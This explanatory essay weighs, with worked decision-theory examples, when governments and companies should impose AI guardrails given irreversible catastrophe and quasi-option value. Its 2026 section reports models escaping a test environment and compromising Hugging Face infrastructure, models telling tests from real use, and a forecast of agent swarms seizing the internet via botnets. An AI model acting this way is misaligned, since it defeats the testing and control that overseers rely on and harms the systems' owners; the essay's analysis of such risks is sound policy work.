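# AI guardrails and irreversible catastrophe: the costs and benefits of acting early or waiting

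## The decision and the two ways of getting it wrong

Governments and companies have to decide when to restrict artificial intelligence (AI), usually before anyone knows how dangerous a particular system is. They can err by restricting a system that would have done no harm, or by leaving alone one that later does great harm. More research would reduce both errors, but it takes time, and developers keep building in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

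Regulators of medicines and chemicals face the same difficulty. AI adds the possibility that the worst mistake would be permanent. Some researchers take that possibility very seriously, while others dismiss it.

### Terms

A guardrail is any binding limit or required safeguard on building, releasing or using an AI system, whether a law or a company's own policy imposes it. Release tests are among the less restrictive guardrails. The developer tests a model before the public gets it, and the result determines whether the model is released and with what protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A licence requires the developer to get permission first. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and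 Bullock (2026) describe and reject a version modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. A compute limit restricts the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. A moratorium on building data centres would be a blunt example.

A pause stops AI development for a time, possibly a very long one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, want a global treaty to ban it with no end date. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) eventually.

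Guardrails limit either an AI system's capabilities or their use. A capability is anything the system is able to do, whether or not it is allowed to. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to explain it, in which case a user who gets around the refusal will get the explanation.

An effect is irreversible if, within the time that matters for the decision, people cannot undo it or would find it too difficult or expensive to undo. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Such a loss would include a world in which people survive but AI systems have permanently taken control. Most irreversible harms are far less severe. An epidemic that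 killed a million people could not be undone, but humanity would still be able to shape its future.

### Four outcomes and some arithmetic

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. Releasing it brings a benefit worth 10 if the model is safe, but does harm worth 200 if it is dangerous. Holding it back brings neither. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
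|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | Harm avoided: 0 | False alarm, with a benefit of 10 forgone: 0 |
| **Do not restrict** | Missed alarm: −200 | Benefit gained: +10 |

A false alarm means restricting something that would have proved safe, and a missed alarm means failing to restrict something that proves dangerous. The person deciding must choose whether to restrict it without knowing which it will prove to be.

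The usual way to choose under that kind of ignorance is to compare expected values, which are found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. If the chance of danger is 5%, release is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200, which is 9.5 − 10, or −0.5. Restriction is worth 0, so it is slightly better. If the chance is 4%, release is worth 9.6 − 8, or +1.6, and is the better choice. The break-even point is 10 ÷ (10 + 200), or about 4.8%. In general, if F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed danger, restriction has the higher expected value whenever the chance of danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

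A regulator following this rule will sometimes restrict systems that are probably safe. If each restricted system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 19 restrictions in 20 will turn out to be false alarms, but the policy will still be right on these figures. Many false alarms are therefore weak evidence that the regulator was too cautious, though they are some evidence that the 5% estimate was too high.

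The result also depends on the guardrail. Suppose that the company runs a release test instead of withholding the model, that the test catches every dangerous model, and that the delay causes a loss of only 1 when the model is safe. The break-even chance of danger then falls to 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, it averts half the expected harm, and the break-even chance rises to about 1%. Kaivanto (2025) insists in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that nobody can state the loss from mistaken intervention without saying what the intervention is.

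Kaivanto's model, which draws on signal detection theory, also includes a middle course between stopping a technology and allowing it. When one error has a far larger expected loss than the other, the regulator should immediately choose the option that avoids it. When the expected losses are closer, the best policy is to "wait and monitor", because new evidence could still change the decision. This holds only if the evidence helps to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. If it doesn't, the regulator should act at once to avoid the error with the larger expected loss.

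The zeros in the top row of the table are disputed. Bostrom denies that holding AI back is a risk-free baseline, because people go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Those deaths belong in the table as part of the harm from a false alarm, and they can make that harm very large.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes for granted

Many governments already make this kind of calculation. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials list the effects of a proposed rule, put a money value on each, weight the uncertain ones by their probability, discount those far in the future, and compare total costs with total benefits. ICLE, a US law-and-economics research centre, says in its comments on AI regulation that a rule should meet the standard test of correcting a demonstrated market failure, using a tool that fits the failure, and having benefits that exceed its costs.

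This works tolerably well for vehicle standards, for example. If a regulator sets the wrong limit, it can see the mistake in the accident figures and change the limit. It can also use those figures to estimate probabilities for the next analysis. Correcting mistakes and estimating probabilities are both harder when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe.

The first is the assumption that people can correct their mistakes. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can learn from the error and revise the rule. This does not automatically favour restriction, because rules can be hard to undo as well. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than their designers expect. Still, unlike extinction, a bad statute can be repealed, though with some loss and delay.

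The second assumption is that somebody can estimate the probabilities. If the harm in the table rises from 200 to 20,000, the break-even chance of danger drops to about 1 in 2,000. Restriction is then the better choice if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and release is better if it is 1 in 10,000, but nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened. The larger the possible harm, the more the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from the evidence. Some theorists therefore drop probabilities altogether, for instance by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

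### The precautionary principle

Environmental policymakers faced this problem decades before AI policymakers did. The precautionary principle is a family of rules holding that lack of proof of harm is no reason to postpone protection. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. Kaivanto counts more than 20 definitions, which differ so much that we learn little from hearing that someone supports or opposes the principle unless we know which definition they mean.

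Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not delay cost-effective measures because they lack "full scientific certainty". It rules out only that argument for inaction, and it does not specify who bears the burden of proof. Kaivanto takes "cost-effective" to mean that benefits exceed costs, and on that reading the weak form is compatible with the arithmetic above.

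Strong forms of the precautionary principle go back at least to the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982. A much-cited one dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment. It does not require the harm to be serious, and it does not mention cost. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. The participants objected that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves the victims to prove the damage afterwards.

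A still stricter version, which Kaivanto takes from a 2002 text, would block an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, it demands complete certainty, which is more than a criminal court requires. No new general-purpose technology could pass, and Winter and Bullock object that such a rule ignores the harm that restriction can do. In terms of the table, it treats a false alarm as harmless. Some opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake. Under "permissionless innovation", a doctrine popularised by the US policy writer Adam Thierer, developers may proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Taken strictly, this gives no weight to a missed alarm until someone has proved that serious harm is likely.

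Much of the disagreement over AI is about this burden of proof. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

### Collingridge's dilemma

All these rules are for acting on the evidence at a given moment, and they deal less with how the choices change over time. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a trap now named after him. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he wrote that a society can control a technology early on but does not then know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

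The first half of the dilemma is a problem of knowledge, and the second is largely a problem of politics and money. As a technology spreads, people and institutions adjust their habits to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later loss of control to the groups that form around the technology and have an interest in keeping it. AI may already be some way into this process. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users and that developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

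To make technology easier to control, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people could later correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite his dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. The dilemma is a generalisation, and how far it holds for any one technology is an empirical question. For AI, the important quantity is the closing window, meaning the chance that a guardrail a government could impose today will later be impossible to impose or will no longer work.

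### Two meanings of "waiting"

The advice to "wait and see" is used in this debate to support two opposite policies. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators should wait to see where problems arise, while companies go on building and selling. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people to "collectively choose to wait", meaning that developers should not build AGI until there is agreement on a better path. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

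In both arguments, we know little now, expect to know more later, and should avoid a step that would be hard to reverse. Quasi-option value, economists' term for the expected gain from keeping a choice open so that later information can inform it, can therefore support either one. But the step to avoid is passing a premature law in Rinehart's argument and building the machine in the forum essay's.

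"Waiting to deploy" and "waiting to regulate" are better names, because the two fall in different rows of the table. A company that waits to deploy a capability is in the top row for as long as it waits, and the capability's benefits are postponed. A government that waits to regulate leaves the decision to the companies, and unless they restrain themselves, everyone is in the bottom row and exposed to a missed alarm. Both kinds of waiting can happen at once, as when a company holds back a model that no law forbids it to release.

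### The question in 2026

Until recently, this subject was fairly abstract. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testing, the guardrail many others rely on, has meanwhile become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. They also found that most risk management remained voluntary. According to Winter and Bullock, existing laws in California, New York and the European Union tend to require developers to publish or report their plans for catastrophic risks.

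There are four positions on what to do. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would put guardrails in place before capabilities arrive and prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence. Rinehart would rely on existing law and regulate only once problems appear. Bostrom counts the people who die while a beneficial technology is delayed, and under many assumptions favours moving quickly to AGI, with at most a brief pause before full deployment. Winter and Bullock would have governments avoid heavy restrictions for now, but spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal authority needed to impose them. They argue that this preparation takes years and must begin before the danger is plain.

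## How decision analysis values a choice that can be lost

In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land first put a value on keeping a choice open. Their result holds only under certain conditions.

### The land problem

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain process as though its outcome were known. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restated their argument in its simplest form. An owner of a tract of land must decide in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop it, and development is permanent. She knows what each choice would bring her in the first period, but she won't learn what each would bring in the second until that period starts.

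An owner who has kept the land wild can look at the facts before she chooses again. If the wild land proves valuable, she keeps it, and if not, she builds. An owner who built in the first period has to take the later benefits of development, however they turn out. It is therefore a mistake to replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages and pick the choice with the higher total, as a conventional analyst would. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, did this.

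The gain from being able to look first is the quasi-option value. If D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E stands for expected value, then:

Quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The first term is what the owner expects if she learns the facts and then takes the better choice. The second is what she expects if she must choose before learning them and takes whichever choice looks better on average. The first is never smaller, because she can always ignore the facts, and it is larger whenever they might change her choice. Both results hold even if she does not dislike risk.

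The French economist Claude Henry published an equivalent result in the same year. W. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) later defined quasi-option value more exactly, as the value of information given that the owner has not yet developed the land. The paper distinguished this from the overall value of information in the decision.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses partly hypothetical numbers to estimate quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible choice. The example is a mountain tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco, home to a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and is immune to several major corn viruses. The paper assumes a 25% chance that preserving the tract would bring any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. Expected future benefits were much higher for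 development ($3.111 billion) than for preservation ($0.763 billion). But the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so the owner should not develop the tract yet unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. An owner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop it if the immediate benefits were greater by any amount.

Development may still be worthwhile when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare this value to a tax on development that corrects the choices of someone who has forgotten that better information is coming. They quote Arrow and Fisher's original paper, which held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, and that these are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". They also agree with a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is not a separate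 benefit to add to the analysis. An analyst who has modelled the chance to learn and decide later has already included it, so adding a premium for irreversibility would count it twice.

### Three conditions

Quasi-option value counts against acting now only if the act is irreversible, more information is coming, and the decision-maker will still be able to choose when it arrives.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the organisation's manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a secondary forest may grow back on converted farmland, though with a different ecology. The easier it is to restore the forest, the less an owner gains by waiting. The prospect of information matters just as much, since waiting gains nothing unless someone can learn more in time to use it. As Fisher explains, the ability to postpone a decision and the learning that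 happens in the meantime are valuable only in combination.

A company that holds back a model can usually release it later, so waiting to deploy tends to meet the last condition. Waiting to regulate may not meet it if competition or the spread of copied models takes away the option to regulate in the meantime.

### The same idea for a factory

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the argument in their 1994 book on business investment. In the version that Fisher uses, a firm can build a factory that will make one widget per period forever, but it cannot recover the cost of building. The firm knows today's price, but next period the price will rise or fall and stay at its new level.

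Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory costs $1,000, the discount rate is 10%, and the price is $100 this year and will be either $150 or $50 from next year on, with equal chances. If the firm builds now, it expects $100 this year plus an average of $100 every year after, and those later payments are worth $1,000 today. The total is $1,100, which is $100 more than the cost, so the factory passes the standard test.

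The firm could instead wait a year. If the price rises to $150, the factory will be worth $1,650, for a profit of $650. If it falls to $50, the factory will be worth $550, and the firm will not build. The expected profit is half of $650, or $325, which is worth about $295 today. Waiting gives up a year's sales but yields nearly three times the expected profit of building now, because the firm builds only if the price rises.

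### Example A: waiting to deploy

The same arithmetic applies to a company that can deploy a new AI system now or one period later. The figures are again invented. The system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Once the company deploys it, nobody can undo the consequences, which are worth +100 later if the system is safe and −400 if it is dangerous. Deploying one period early adds 5.

If the company deploys now, the expected value is 5 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400. That is 5 + 90 − 40, or 55.

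If it waits and learns for certain whether its system is safe, it deploys a safe system and shelves a dangerous one. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90.

If it waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later without the extra 5, for an expected value of 50. It would still take that gamble, because shelving the system is worth 0.

Waiting therefore gains 35 if the company's research settles the question and loses 5 if it does not. If L is the chance that it does, waiting is worth 90L + 50(1 − L), or 50 + 40L. This exceeds 55 when L is greater than 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%, so waiting can be the better choice even when the research will probably not settle the question.

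The quasi-option value is 90 − 50, or 40. A company that had already decided to hold the system back should pay up to 40 for research certain to settle the matter. One that would otherwise deploy at once should pay no more than 35, because it also gives up the 5 by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish quasi-option value from the overall value of information in this way, and show that quasi-option value is never the smaller. The OECD prefers to define quasi-option value by comparing waiting with the best immediate commitment, which would make it 35 here.

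Fisher argued that the environmental measure and Dixit and Pindyck's are formally equivalent. But his proof cancels terms that match only if waiting would be better even without news, which is not true in this example. The OECD cites a later proof by Christian Traeger that the two measures are related but distinct. The dispute is about what to call the 5 and does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting.

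The early benefit matters much more. If deploying early brought 20 instead of 5, waiting would be better only if the chance of learning the truth exceeded 50%. If it brought more than 40, the company should deploy at once even if it were certain to learn the truth by waiting. Anyone who thinks an AI system would save many lives in the first year will assign a large number to the early benefit.

The example also considers only the company. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system in the meantime, waiting does not avert the loss of 400. If the harm falls mainly on strangers, the company may not count all of it. The example also assumes that anything the company learns is correct, but a real test can pass a dangerous system or fail a safe one, which makes it worth less than 40.

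### When only use brings knowledge

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the owner would learn about the land without building on it. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning, and conceded that the result does not hold for dependent learning, where the development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The prospect of learning is then a reason to do some development now. Fisher and Hanemann thought dependent learning was less common with environmental harms, since botanists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat.

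Before giving outsiders access to an AI model, a laboratory can test whether it gives useful help with a pathogen. Without millions of users, it is harder to discover how people will come to depend on a chatbot. If only deployment could reveal the danger in example A, waiting would be worth 50 and deploying 55, so the company should deploy.

That assumes the only choices are full deployment and none. Suppose a limited trial had an even chance of exposing the danger. It would be worth 50 + 40 × 0.5, or 70, before subtracting its cost, so it would beat immediate deployment if it cost less than 15. Fisher and Hanemann therefore emphasize how much development is needed to get the information. If a little is enough, the case for learning by doing supports a small trial rather than full deployment. The trial itself must also be unable to cause the irreversible harm, which rules out publishing a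 model's weights as an experiment.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), of the venture firm Omega Venture Partners, builds this middle choice into a model of businesses adopting AI. A firm can deploy fully, run a pilot or wait. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when the skills the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs. If uncertainty about AI progress grows but the average forecast stays the same, waiting and piloting become more attractive (or at least no less so), and the value of deploying now does not change. Faster expected progress can also delay full deployment, since a firm committed to today's system may benefit little from later improvements. The model counts only the firm's own profits, so it does not directly address harm to others. It does show that decision-makers often have options besides deploying and waiting.

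### Example B: waiting to regulate

Now suppose a government expects companies to deploy the technology unless it stops them. There is again a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous and will cause a loss of 400. A guardrail costs 10 and prevents the whole loss if it is in place in time. The government can impose it now or wait one period, but if it waits, there is a probability q that it will lose the ability to impose the guardrail in time. These figures are losses, so lower is better.

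If the government acts now, it pays 10 whatever the truth is.

Suppose first that it waits and is certain to learn the truth. If the technology is safe, it does nothing and loses nothing. If the technology is dangerous and the window is still open, it imposes the guardrail and loses 10. If the technology is dangerous and the window has closed, it loses 400. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × [10(1 − q) + 400q], or 1 + 39q. Acting now is better when 10 is less than 1 + 39q, or when q exceeds 9 ÷ 39, about 23%.

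Suppose instead that the government waits and learns nothing. If the window is still open, it should impose the guardrail anyway, since a loss of 10 is better than an expected loss of 40. If the window has closed, it faces the expected loss of 40. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 10(1 − q) + 40q, or 10 + 30q. That is more than 10 for any q above zero, so a government that will learn nothing has no reason to wait.

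With a 50% chance of learning, the expected loss from waiting is the average of those two results, 5.5 + 34.5q. Acting now is then better when q exceeds 4.5 ÷ 34.5, or about 13%.

So far, the government could not recover any of the 10 after acting. Suppose now that it recovers 8 if good news lets it lift the guardrail. With full learning, acting now costs 10 if the technology is dangerous and 2 if it is safe, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8. Acting now beats waiting when 2.8 is less than 1 + 39q, so the threshold for q falls to 1.8 ÷ 39, or about 5%.

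| Acting now is better if the chance of the window closing exceeds | Certain to learn | 50% chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| **No cost recovered when the guardrail is lifted** | 23% | 13% |
| **8 of the 10 recovered** | 5% | 3% |

The same method supports waiting in example A and acting early in example B. In example A, deployment is the irreversible act, and a company that waits keeps both of its choices. In example B, a government that waits may lose one of its choices. A guardrail that the government can easily lift is like the undeveloped land, because it leaves both choices available next period. A guardrail that the government could never lift would itself be irreversible, which is why opponents of AI bills often apply the argument for waiting to statutes.

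These thresholds depend heavily on the chance of danger. With full learning and no recovery, the threshold is about 10% if the chance of danger is 20%, and about 49% if the chance is 5%. Below a 2.5% chance, the guardrail costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, so the government should not impose it now, however likely the window is to close. Recovery lets the government act on much weaker evidence of danger. If it can recover 8 of the guardrail's cost of 10, the guardrail is worth imposing now even at a 1% chance of danger, provided q exceeds about 51%.

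Several simplifications in example B favour waiting. The example assumes that no harm occurs during the waiting period, but the OECD notes that damage from global warming keeps growing while governments postpone their decisions. The example also treats the arrival of evidence and the closing of the window as unrelated, although in Collingridge's dilemma they are linked. If good evidence arrives only after the window has closed, waiting for it has no quasi-option value.

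Other simplifications in the example favour acting: it assumes that the guardrail works perfectly and that the government already knows which one it will need. A guardrail that prevented only half of the loss would raise the first threshold from 23% to about 47%. If the evidence would also show the government how to design a better guardrail, waiting would be worth more than it is in the example.

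### When expected learning calls for less caution

Arrow and Fisher's model does not prove that the prospect of better evidence always favours avoiding the irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann could establish this result only for a choice between full development and none, and Hanemann notes that some of the conclusions need modifying when development is a matter of degree. Many policy choices are matters of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how strict to make a safety test.

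In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a more general test for cases where the first decision is an amount. How much one more unit would help or hurt later depends on what people will believe once the evidence is in. If the graph of this marginal value against their later beliefs bends downwards (is concave), the first amount should be smaller when better evidence is expected. If it bends upwards (is convex), the amount should be larger. If the graph is neither concave throughout nor convex throughout, the test is inconclusive.

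Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good whose use may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how bad the damage is. The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much of the good people use today. People who will know more can manage the danger better, which lets them use more now. But their future also depends on findings they cannot predict, so prudent people use less now in case the findings are bad.

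Gollier and colleagues found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. If u is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″. In the utility function economists use most, relative risk aversion is a constant γ, so these equal γ/c and (γ + 1)/c at consumption c. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, which holds only if γ is below 1. Economists often assume values above 1, in which case this effect favours less prevention now. It is separate from Arrow and Fisher's effect and can work against it.

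Precautions can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the conflict this creates for pollution that accumulates. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to spend less today on pollution-control equipment in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money can't be recovered. Which consideration is stronger depends on the problem. The two rows for example B in the table show the same conflict, since the threshold falls from 23% to 5% only because less of the guardrail's cost is sunk.

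Some economists had inferred from the land result that countries should cut emissions more if they expected better information. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test cannot support that inference. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, countries should cut emissions less now if they expected to learn more about the damage than if they did not. Large cuts could still be right in both cases. The finding also comes from one model of warming, so it does not show how strict to be with AI.

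In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) ask whether economic theory justifies the precautionary principle and look for the conditions under which it does.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the benefits that forests bring to the rest of the world. But when researchers surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up another year's learning came to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. These results differ widely and neither concerns AI, so it would be unwise to assume that quasi-option value is either large or negligible for AI.

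### What makes a loss irreversible

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that in one sense every choice is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time and choose again. Someone who spends a morning at work will never get that morning back. A rule against irreversible acts, taken literally, would therefore forbid everything.

Sunstein distinguishes between different meanings of "irreversible." Sometimes people mean that an act would be expensive to undo and that waiting would bring useful information. This meaning is the one relevant to quasi-option value, and it applies to dams and statutes as much as to AI systems. At other times they mean that no payment or substitute could make up for the loss, as when a species dies out. That can be a strong reason to avoid an act even if nobody expects to learn anything by waiting.

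Irreversibility, in either sense, doesn't decide the matter unless we also consider how bad the loss would be. Suppose the dangerous outcome in example A were −20 instead of −400, and just as permanent. Deploying now would be worth 5 + 90 − 2, or 93, while waiting with full learning would still be worth 90. The company should deploy at once, even though it could never reverse the decision. A year of delayed cures is as irreversible as a published set of model weights. To compare them, we have to ask how many people each would harm, how badly, and whether anything could replace what they lost.

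## The case for guardrails before capabilities

In example B, a government should act at once if its chance of losing the power to restrict the technology is above about 23%. That threshold falls to about 5% if the government could recover most of the guardrail's cost. People who want guardrails before capabilities think this chance is high for AI. They want governments to regulate now and companies to delay deployment.

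### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the losses that AI could cause, including an existential catastrophe, are irreversible.
2. Guardrails take a long time to design, enact and enforce.
3. An AI system capable of causing such a loss may arrive before the guardrail is ready.
4. Once it has arrived, the guardrail may be impossible to impose or may no longer work.
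5. Governments should therefore put the guardrail in place before the capability arrives.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a guardrail introduced in time might prevent no harm, or its drawbacks might outweigh the harm it prevents. The argument therefore also depends on an unstated premise, that people can already design a guardrail whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Opponents of the argument reject different premises.

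| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI could cause irreversible losses | The catastrophe is speculative, and courts can deal with the harms AI does cause |
| Guardrails take a long time | Governments can act within weeks in an emergency |
| The capability may arrive first | Progress will slow, or people will adopt AI slowly enough to adapt |
| The guardrail may come too late to work | Governments have often regulated technologies already in use, and AI can help defend against dangerous AI |
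| A guardrail designed now would be worth its cost (unstated) | Nobody can design a guardrail for a capability that does not exist, and delay costs lives |

Two of the premises are only about what "may" happen, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely those events are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives before the guardrail is ready, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the guardrail can no longer be adopted. The chance of losing the option is then 25%, just above the 23% threshold. If either probability were half as large, the chance would be 12.5%, and a government that expected to learn the truth should wait unless it could recover much of the guardrail's cost.

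The decision to act early should depend on how likely the window for restricting AI is to close if AI is dangerous, since a government loses nothing by being unable to restrict a safe technology. That likelihood may be higher than the overall likelihood of the window closing, because a dangerous system could itself prevent governments from restricting it.

### How a government could lose the option

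Extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems would end every option. A lesser loss of control might also be hard to reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A government would then have to clear the software from machines worldwide, many outside its jurisdiction.

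This is a forecast, and even the botnet would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Loss of control would be the most complete way to lose the option, but the evidence that it could happen is also the least direct, because no AI system has permanently escaped human control.

The spread of models and know-how is much better documented. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can no longer restrict the model by regulating the developer. Rivals can also copy a capability without the weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. During a dispute over open-weight models in summer 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had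 denied ever advocating a ban on them.

How long a government has to restrict a capability before anyone can download it depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months, and the government started preparing a guardrail when closed models first had the capability and took three years, anyone could download the capability two and a half years before the guardrail took effect. The government would have lost control of that capability, but it could still restrict the training of stronger models, which requires data centres and chips that are much harder to copy than a file.

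Economic dependence works more gradually. Suppose the guardrail in example B costs 10 today but would cost 50 once businesses relied on the technology. The chance of danger needed to justify it would then rise from 2.5% to 12.5% (50 ÷ 400). Dependence therefore matters most when the evidence is incomplete. A government that put the chance of danger at 10% would no longer act, though one with proof of danger still would.

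Companies can use that dependence in negotiations. According to *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from entire regions, and AI companies might do so more often. So far, however, dependence on AI may be fairly shallow. In *We have to manage the AI revolution* (The Irish Times, 2026), the economics columnist Martin Wolf cites an International Labour Organization finding that only 3.3% of jobs worldwide are in the category most exposed to generative AI. He also points out that AI has increased the supply of apps without a matching rise in their use.

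Those who gain from a technology may also persuade legislators to give up the power to regulate it. In 2025, a US federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported that Amodei called it "far too blunt". According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, he objected that without a federal plan, states would be unable to act under the moratorium and there would be no national policy to fall back on. The Senate removed the moratorium before the bill passed. Another federal bill would, for three years, block state laws on the development of AI models but not on their deployment. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes this as a concession in exchange for what could be an extremely strong federal law.

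These bills show that a legislature can deliberately end the opportunity to adopt guardrails for all AI systems at once, even without any advance in capability. The head of a leading AI company opposed the moratorium, so the interests involved are divided.

Algorithmic progress can weaken a guardrail over time. CFG cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10 units of computing power to build today, and that the law limits every developer to 1. At that rate, the capability will take 3.3 units after one year and 1.1 after two, and soon afterwards it will fall below the limit. To keep the same margin of safety, the government would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After three years, the limit would be 1/27 of its original level and would restrict a lot of harmless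 work.

Imposing the limit earlier gains about two years but does not solve this problem. The extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer or to design a better guardrail. The calculation holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the limit. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, the limit would slow that progress too and stay effective for longer.

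Guardrails can sometimes become easier to impose over time. CFG suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents that force political leaders to respond. This counts against the premise that a late guardrail may be impossible to impose, but only for incidents that people survive and can learn from.

### How long guardrails take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it took effect in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to apply in August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law moved that date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, or more than seven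 for those products. In the United States, Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028.

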